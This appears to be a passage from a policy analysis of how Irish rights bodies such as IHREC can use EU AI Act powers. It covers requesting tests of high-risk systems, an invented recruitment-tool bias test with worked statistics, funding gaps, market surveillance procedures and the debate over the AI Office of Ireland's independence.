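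The duty is less certain if the European AI Office supervises the tool's provider. The Workplace Relations Commission could ask the Office to assess the tool if it had good reasons to suspect a breach of the AI Act, and the Office would have to reply within four months. But unequal results may not amount to a breach. Testing the tool at the employer's premises might be simpler, since the employer remains under Irish supervision. A test that compares the tool's inputs with its outputs does not require the provider's code.

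### Running the test

The regulator has to organise the test but need not carry it out, so it could hire a university or a commercial laboratory. It can also seek advice from EU testing support structures, which the Commission must designate under Article 84 of the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Rights bodies are not entitled to ask these structures for advice themselves.

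Article 77 does not specify the type of test. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that it does not refer to the AI Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions, and they take this to suggest that a rights body can request any kind of test. A regulator could run the system on invented cases, rerun old ones from the logs or examine the training data.

The regulator must work with the "close involvement" of the rights body. According to IHREC, under the draft interpretative note this means that the regulator consults the rights body on the test plan, shares the detailed outputs and conclusions, and has a named contact there during testing. IHREC wants involvement at every stage, so that the method addresses the rights question. This is sensible, because a product regulator working alone might measure a tool's overall accuracy, while IHREC needs a comparison between groups. Section 59(4) mentions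 only the results, but it also requires the regulator to follow Article 77(3), so the duty of close involvement applies in Ireland too.

The test must take place within a "reasonable time", which under the draft note depends on urgency, complexity and the regulator's capacity. IHREC asked for the severity of the risk and the likely effect on people to be considered too, and for indicative time limits with a fast track for urgent cases. Capacity is a risky criterion, since a government could lengthen the reasonable time by leaving its regulators short of staff. Delay can also leave a complainant out of time to take legal action. In Ireland, someone who suspects discrimination in recruitment normally has six months to bring a claim, which the Workplace Relations Commission can extend to twelve for good reason, so she should not wait for a test before bringing it.

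### An invented example

Suppose IHREC receives complaints about a recruitment tool and obtains its technical file through the Workplace Relations Commission. The file gives an overall error rate of 10% but no breakdown by ethnicity, so the tool could be much less accurate for some ethnic groups than for others. For example, if 90% of applicants belong to the ethnic majority, an error rate of 8% for them and 28% for everyone else would give the same overall rate.

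IHREC makes a reasoned request, and the Workplace Relations Commission hires a contractor to run a test. The contractor writes two sets of 1,000 applications with the same spread of qualifications, one with names that suggest applicants from the majority and the other with names that suggest applicants from a minority. The tool shortlists 300 applications from the majority set and 210 from the minority set.

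The shortlisting rates are 30% and 21%, a gap of 9 percentage points. Dividing 21 by 30 gives a ratio of 0.70, so the tool shortlists the minority applications 70% as often as the others. Some gap could arise by chance, because two samples rarely give identical results even if the tool treats both groups alike. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For two separate samples, it is:

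√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points

The gap is more than four and a half times the standard error. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 such tests. With only 100 applications in each set, however, the same rates would give a standard error of about 6 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

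This is strong evidence of a disparity, but it does not prove that anyone broke the law. If the tool marked applications down because of the names, that would point to direct discrimination, or treating someone less favourably because of their ethnicity. If it reacted to something else that differed between the sets, such as where applicants went to school, that could be indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. EU law sets no ratio below which a disparity automatically becomes unlawful.

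How the employer used the tool also matters. If a recruiter read every application regardless of the shortlist, the tool may not explain why a particular woman was rejected. The test result could still help her, because under EU equality law, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

Several mistakes in the design could spoil the test. The two sets of applications might match in overall qualifications but not in qualifications for each type of job. The names might suggest a difference in age or social class as well as ethnicity. The contractor might test a newer version of the tool than the employer uses, or set a different cut-off score. If the provider knew which applications were part of the test, it could adjust the tool while the test ran.

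A less obvious mistake is to run the sets separately through a tool that shortlists a fixed share of each batch. A tool that always picks the top quarter would pick 250 from each set, however biased it was. The contractor would have to mix the sets, preferably with ordinary applications as well.

The contractor could also submit each application twice, changing only the name. This design is stronger because the qualifications cannot differ between the sets. But the two samples would no longer be independent, so the formula above would not apply. The analyst would instead look at the pairs in which only one version made the shortlist.

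### Staff and money

To use the power well, IHREC needs staff who would notice that the file had no breakdown by ethnicity and who could challenge a flawed test plan. OCO expects to receive descriptions of system architecture and training data, and warned that without technical expertise it might miss their significance or fail to make a well-founded request. It wanted lawyers to draft requests, staff trained to work with regulators during a test, and an internal procedure for deciding when to ask for one.

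In 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked all nine authorities whether they had received extra resources. According to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*, seven replied, but the Electoral Commission and the Data Protection Commission did not. None of the seven had received additional funding since the government named them in October 2024, and some said they had been told the government did not intend to provide any.

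Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025) reported that ICCL also believed only the Data Protection Commission had the necessary technical knowledge. ICCL's belief is weaker evidence than the answers about money, which came from the authorities themselves, but OCO's submission nine months later supports it for at least one authority. The survey took place a year before the powers began, and later budgets may have changed the position.

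The refusal that some authorities reported is consistent with the government's position in 2024 that if the role brings no new tasks, it needs no new funding. But the powers are of little use to an authority that cannot afford to exercise them.

IHREC has repeatedly asked for funding. In its 2024 submission, before the government named it, IHREC stressed that it would need adequate funding, technical resources and staff. It later told a parliamentary committee that it needed dedicated, ring-fenced funding over several years, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent*. Ring-fencing would keep AI work and IHREC's other legal work from drawing on the same budget. In May 2026, IHREC warned in *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* that the planned system of oversight was "inadequately resourced".

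IHREC also has a legal argument for more funding, because two EU directives adopted in 2024 require member states to give equality bodies adequate resources. In its December 2025 letter, it argued that Article 77 had widened the area in which it could act and that its funding should reflect this. The argument is good, but it does not help the ombudsmen, which are not equality bodies.

The 2026 Act did little to meet these requests. Section 37 provides for advances of money to the AI Office of Ireland, but no section does the same for the nine rights bodies. Under section 9, the AI Office must help competent authorities obtain technical and legal expertise. This duty covers the Data Protection Commission and Coimisiún na Meán in their other role as market surveillance authorities, but not IHREC or the Ombudsman for Children's Office. The Ombudsman for Children's Office had asked for access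 to this expertise and for a programme of support from the AI Office.

Because the regulator organises the test, it will probably bear most of the technical cost. The nine rights bodies have little reason to keep separate teams of engineers, since each might request a test only once every few years. Shrishak's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation*, written for ICCL, proposed a shared pool of independent technical, legal and fundamental rights experts whom both the regulators and the rights bodies could call on. These experts could help design a test and interpret the results. Each rights body would still need at least one staff member who could read a technical file and notice what was missing.

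## Working with the market surveillance authorities

The AI Act does not let IHREC order anyone to fix a recruitment tool, even if a test shows that the tool shortlists one ethnic group less often than another. Only a market surveillance authority can do that, and for recruitment tools in Ireland that authority is the Workplace Relations Commission. The rights bodies therefore depend on the regulators to get problems fixed as well as to obtain documents. The Act also requires regulators to tell the rights bodies about some problems and to involve them in dealing with others.

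### What the regulators owe the rights bodies

The provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happen, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the AI Act lists four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. When a regulator receives a report of a rights breach, Article 73(7) requires it to inform the rights bodies. Section 57 of the 2026 Act gives effect to this duty.

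These reports will probably be rare. A hospital will notice if a patient dies, but a vendor may never find out that its tool rejects too many women, and it has little reason to report that its own product broke equality law. The duty is also a poor fit for some of the nine authorities. The Environmental Protection Agency would most want to hear about pollution or a failure in the water supply, but Article 73(7) covers only breaches of fundamental rights law. Section 57 does not seem to widen the duty, because it starts from any serious incident but then refers back to Article 73(7). The agency would be safer asking the regulators to agree to pass on reports of pollution and water supply failures.

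Regulators must also copy incident reports to the AI Office of Ireland, which records them in an AI register. Section 43 requires the register to be "secure and accessible" but does not make clear who may consult it. If the rights bodies could search it, they might spot patterns that individual notices would not reveal. In May 2026, IHREC asked for a different register, listing the AI systems that public bodies use.

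If a market surveillance authority examines an AI system and identifies a risk to fundamental rights, Article 79(2) also requires it to inform the relevant rights bodies and "fully cooperate" with them. Under Article 82, it must consult them before finding that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

Article 77(1b), added by the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires regulators and rights bodies to help each other. When the government published its list of nine rights bodies in 2024, it said they would have no new obligations, which is no longer quite true. In its December 2025 letter, IHREC worried that such a duty might dilute the rights bodies' authority or make them look like general AI enforcers. The final text largely addresses this concern by protecting each body's powers and independence. The duty also covers exchanges of information needed to enforce other EU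 laws, so a regulator could not refuse to help IHREC merely because IHREC was enforcing equality law.

### From a test result to an order

Suppose IHREC has the result of the invented test, a gap of 9 percentage points between the two groups' shortlisting rates. Article 79 then divides the decisions as follows.

| Step | Who decides | IHREC's part | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an evaluation | Workplace Relations Commission, if it has "sufficient reason" to think the tool presents a risk | Supplies the test result and the complaints | None |
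| Evaluate the tool and decide whether it breaches the AI Act | Workplace Relations Commission, where applicable in cooperation with IHREC | Receives information and contributes its expertise | None |
| Order correction, withdrawal or recall | Workplace Relations Commission | No formal role | The company has 15 working days at most |
| Ban or restrict the tool provisionally if the company does not act | Workplace Relations Commission | No formal role | "Without undue delay" for notifying the Commission and other member states |
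| Object to the ban | Another member state's regulator or the European Commission | No formal role | Three months from notification |
| Settle the objection | European Commission | No formal role | Six months from notification |

The Workplace Relations Commission evaluates the tool against the AI Act, not equality law, so the gap is not in itself a breach. But the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, and the gap might lead the regulator to find that this provider had not done so properly. During the evaluation, the provider and the employer must cooperate with IHREC "as necessary". This helps IHREC because Article 77 no longer obliges companies to answer it directly.

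The company has at most 15 working days to obey the order, and the regulator can set a shorter period. This limit does not apply to the evaluation, which could take many months. Under the general EU rules on market surveillance, the company normally has at least 10 working days to comment before the regulator issues the order, unless the matter is urgent.

In Ireland, the regulator could issue the order as a contravention notice. Ignoring one without reasonable excuse is an offence. According to Lynch and Davis, the maximum penalty is a class A fine and six months in prison. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, so an Irish case could also help applicants in other member states.

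If the tool is found to comply with the AI Act, Article 82 applies. The Workplace Relations Commission must consult IHREC, and if the Workplace Relations Commission then finds that the tool still presents a risk to fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove that risk. It sets the deadline, and the limit of 15 working days does not apply. Article 82 could be especially useful before December 2027, because providers of Annex III systems will have few duties to breach until then. A provider might object that its system does not count as high-risk until the remaining duties begin.

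These procedures may not cover AI in products such as toys and medical devices. If the law on the product has an equivalent procedure, regulators use that instead, and it may not require them to involve a rights body. The rights body would then have to rely on the general duty of mutual assistance.

### Early referrals and time limits

The regulator's duty to inform IHREC under Article 79(2) begins only once it has identified a risk to fundamental rights. A regulator used to checking product safety could miss indirect discrimination and so not inform IHREC.

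In its letter, IHREC therefore proposed "no prejudice" referrals. A regulator would contact the rights bodies as soon as it saw signs of a possible problem, even if it had not decided to open an evaluation. The referral would be advisory and would not commit either side to a conclusion. The proposal is good because an early conversation takes little effort and the rights body may know which evidence to look for. But a regulator that referred every doubtful case could overwhelm a small ombudsman's office, so they would need to agree on which cases to refer.

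IHREC also wanted the European Commission's interpretative note to recommend time limits. Under its proposal, regulators would pass on serious incidents the same day or the next working day, with details to follow, and national protocols would set maximum response times for other matters. Article 73(7) sets no deadline in days, although its opening words, "upon receiving a notification", suggest little delay. Article 73(8) gives the regulator seven days after an incident report to take appropriate measures, so if IHREC heard about the incident on the sixth day, it would have almost no chance to influence those measures.

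### The Irish machinery

Ireland has 15 competent authorities (The Irish Times, 2026). Under section 9 of the 2026 Act, the AI Office of Ireland coordinates them, helps them share information and supports joint investigations. Section 45 requires the Office to set up a cooperation forum for "competent authorities responsible for the supervision and enforcement" of the AI Act.

The Data Protection Commission and Coimisiún na Meán qualify for the forum as competent authorities. The other seven rights bodies have no right to a seat, but section 45 does not stop the AI Office from inviting them. The Office should do so, because regulators are likely to use the forum to settle how they handle cases that affect all nine bodies. Under section 21, the Office's board can also set up advisory committees that include outsiders, so it could create one for the rights bodies without any change to the law.

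Section 63 gives all nine a firmer basis for cooperation by allowing a market surveillance authority to sign an agreement with another regulator or a rights body. The agreement must let each party share information the other needs for supervision or enforcement under the AI Act. It must also let a party refrain from performing its own AI Act functions on a matter that another party is handling. IHREC would not have to give up an equality inquiry, because that is not a function under the AI Act.

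An agreement could also contain the time limits that IHREC wants. The parties must put it in writing, send it to the ministers concerned within a month and publish it on a website maintained by or for the regulator, where complainants can see what the regulator has promised. Section 63 sets no penalty for breaking the agreement, and a breach does not invalidate what a regulator does. Two ombudsmen could not use section 63 to make an agreement with each other, because at least one party must be a market surveillance authority.

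Under section 61, anyone can complain to a regulator or to the AI Office of Ireland about a breach of the AI Act. The AI Office can pass the complaint to a regulator or to the European AI Office, and must tell the complainant if it does. A regulator can also pass it on, dismiss it if it is trivial or made in bad faith, or take no further action. Section 61 does not mention sending a complaint to a rights body, but the AI Office and regulators can take "such other action" as they consider appropriate, which is wide enough to allow it. A rejected job applicant who believes a tool discriminated against her should still write to IHREC herself.

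A rights body can also use the complaints procedure, because Article 85 lets any legal person complain if it has grounds to suspect a breach. If the Workplace Relations Commission were slow to open an evaluation, IHREC could make a formal complaint, which the regulator would have to take into account in its market surveillance.

### Regulators that are also rights bodies

The Data Protection Commission's role depends on what an AI system is used for. It is the market surveillance authority for Annex III systems used in policing, migration, the administration of justice and elections, including biometric systems used for those purposes, so it can examine a police face-matching tool and order changes to it directly. For a recruitment tool, it is only one of the fundamental rights authorities.

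When the Data Protection Commission supervises a system itself, it might wrongly assume that no other rights body needs to be involved. If the face-matching tool makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people, for example, the Commission would see a problem with inaccurate personal data, but the mistakes are also a discrimination problem. Article 79(2) requires a regulator to inform all the relevant rights bodies, so the Data Protection Commission should tell IHREC about the tool, even though it is a rights body itself and is already examining the tool. The same applies to Coimisiún na Meán when it acts as a regulator.

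The Workplace Relations Commission is not one of the nine fundamental rights authorities, but it has a different conflict because it both supervises recruitment tools and decides discrimination claims. A rejected applicant might bring her claim to the same organisation that had just found the tool compliant. To avoid any appearance of bias, the Commission would need to keep the staff who evaluate tools separate from the adjudication officers who hear claims.

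### Cases within several mandates

Four of the nine authorities could have an interest in a system that assesses disability payments for children. The regulator should notify all four, because Article 79(2) refers to the relevant authorities in the plural. Each might ask for different documents or a different test, and the regulator could reasonably ask them to agree on a single test plan.

The single national gateway that IHREC proposed could help with such overlaps, provided that the AI Office of Ireland did not filter the notices. IHREC wanted the government to build the gateway around the single point of contact, the body through which other countries and the EU institutions deal with Ireland on the AI Act. The Office now has that role.

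However, the AI Office's duty to help with information sharing covers only competent authorities, which leaves out seven of the nine rights bodies. The Minister for Enterprise could add the gateway to the Office's functions by order under section 10. But section 11 lets the Minister direct the Office to follow government policy on AI, and functions added by order are not exempt, so the gateway could be subject to the ministerial control that IHREC objects to. It would be better to amend section 9 to extend the Office's existing duty to the rights bodies, because the Minister cannot give directions about that duty.

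### Systems that the European AI Office supervises

The European AI Office alone supervises most providers that also make the general-purpose AI model behind their system. The exceptions cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, systems provided by police forces or border authorities, and systems provided by financial institutions for their financial services. The Office also supervises deployers that belong to the same business as the provider.

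Where the European AI Office is in charge, the provider of a high-risk system reports incidents to the Office. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the regulator in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, even if the harm occurred elsewhere. If a German provider's recruitment tool discriminated against applicants in Cork, the information would go to a German regulator, while an Irish regulator would be informed if a Dublin provider's tool caused the same harm in Lisbon. Article 75(1a) also applies most of Article 73 to the Office "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). This should include the duty to inform rights bodies, but the text does not specify which country's bodies the Office must inform.

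The AI Act is also unclear about whom an Irish rights body should ask to act against such a provider. Only a market surveillance authority can make the formal request under Article 75(2a), which has a four-month deadline, and it must do so through the single point of contact. IHREC would have to persuade the Workplace Relations Commission to send a request through the AI Office of Ireland to the European AI Office. The European AI Office would reply to the AI Office of Ireland, and Article 75 does not require anyone to forward the reply to IHREC.

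A complaint is a shorter route, because Article 75a lets the European AI Office act on complaints made under Article 85. IHREC could complain directly to the Office, but the four-month deadline would not apply. Until the Commission clarifies the position, a rights body should use both routes. It should also ask the Irish regulator to examine the deployer, which may be the quickest way to protect the people affected.

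### The dispute over independence

The AI Office of Ireland coordinates the regulators, sorts complaints and forwards requests to Brussels, so its independence matters to the rights bodies. In May 2026, IHREC told a parliamentary committee that the proposed Office was subject to ministerial and executive control. It argued that this was inconsistent with the AI Act, which requires competent authorities to work independently and without bias. IHREC added in its *Observations on the General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill* that the government's wish to attract technology companies might shape policy at the expense of fundamental rights.

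The law firm William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes 85 recommendations* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had raised similar concerns with an earlier committee. That committee recommended that the Office have the independence, expertise and resources to avoid conflicts.

The government said publicly that the Office would be independent. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) called it "an independent statutory body", and Lynch and Davis quote the minister, Peter Burke, calling it a "strong, independent institution". Neither description addresses the objection, which concerns the Minister's specific powers. IHREC was commenting on an outline of the Bill, so the fairest test of its objection is the Act that the Oireachtas passed.

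Section 9(5) makes the Office independent in its functions, but "subject to this Act". Under section 11, the Minister can direct it in writing to comply with government policies on AI, and it must do so. The Minister must lay a copy of the direction before both houses of parliament. The power does not cover the rules on fines, or the Office's work in coordinating regulators, supporting cooperation between them and giving them access to expertise.

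These exemptions protect much of what matters to the nine authorities, but they do not mention the Office's handling of complaints under section 61 or its role as single point of contact. A direction must concern government policy, so the Minister probably could not order the Office to drop a particular complaint. But a policy of leniency towards start-ups could affect how the Office handled complaints generally.

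The Minister also influences the Office in less direct ways, by appointing its seven board members, approving staff numbers and deciding how much money to advance. Later board members must come from a list drawn up by the Public Appointments Service, but the Act exempted the first board. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported those first appointments in August. The chief executive may not criticise government policy when giving evidence to parliamentary committees.

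Even if the Office only coordinates, that is a weak reason to think the AI Act's independence requirement does not apply to it. As Lynch and Davis explain, the single point of contact must be a market surveillance authority, and those authorities must be independent. IHREC's criticism is therefore partly right. Parliament could address much of it by exempting complaints and the single point of contact from ministerial directions.

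A more immediate problem is that some regulators could have conflicts of interest. The Minister for Enterprise and the Health Service Executive (HSE), which also runs public hospitals, are both market surveillance authorities. If the HSE were responsible for supervising an AI system that its own hospitals used to prioritise emergency patients, a rights body would have to ask the HSE to investigate itself. The Ombudsman's own statute would allow it to call for the hospital's files, but it cannot examine clinical judgement, which such a system would support.
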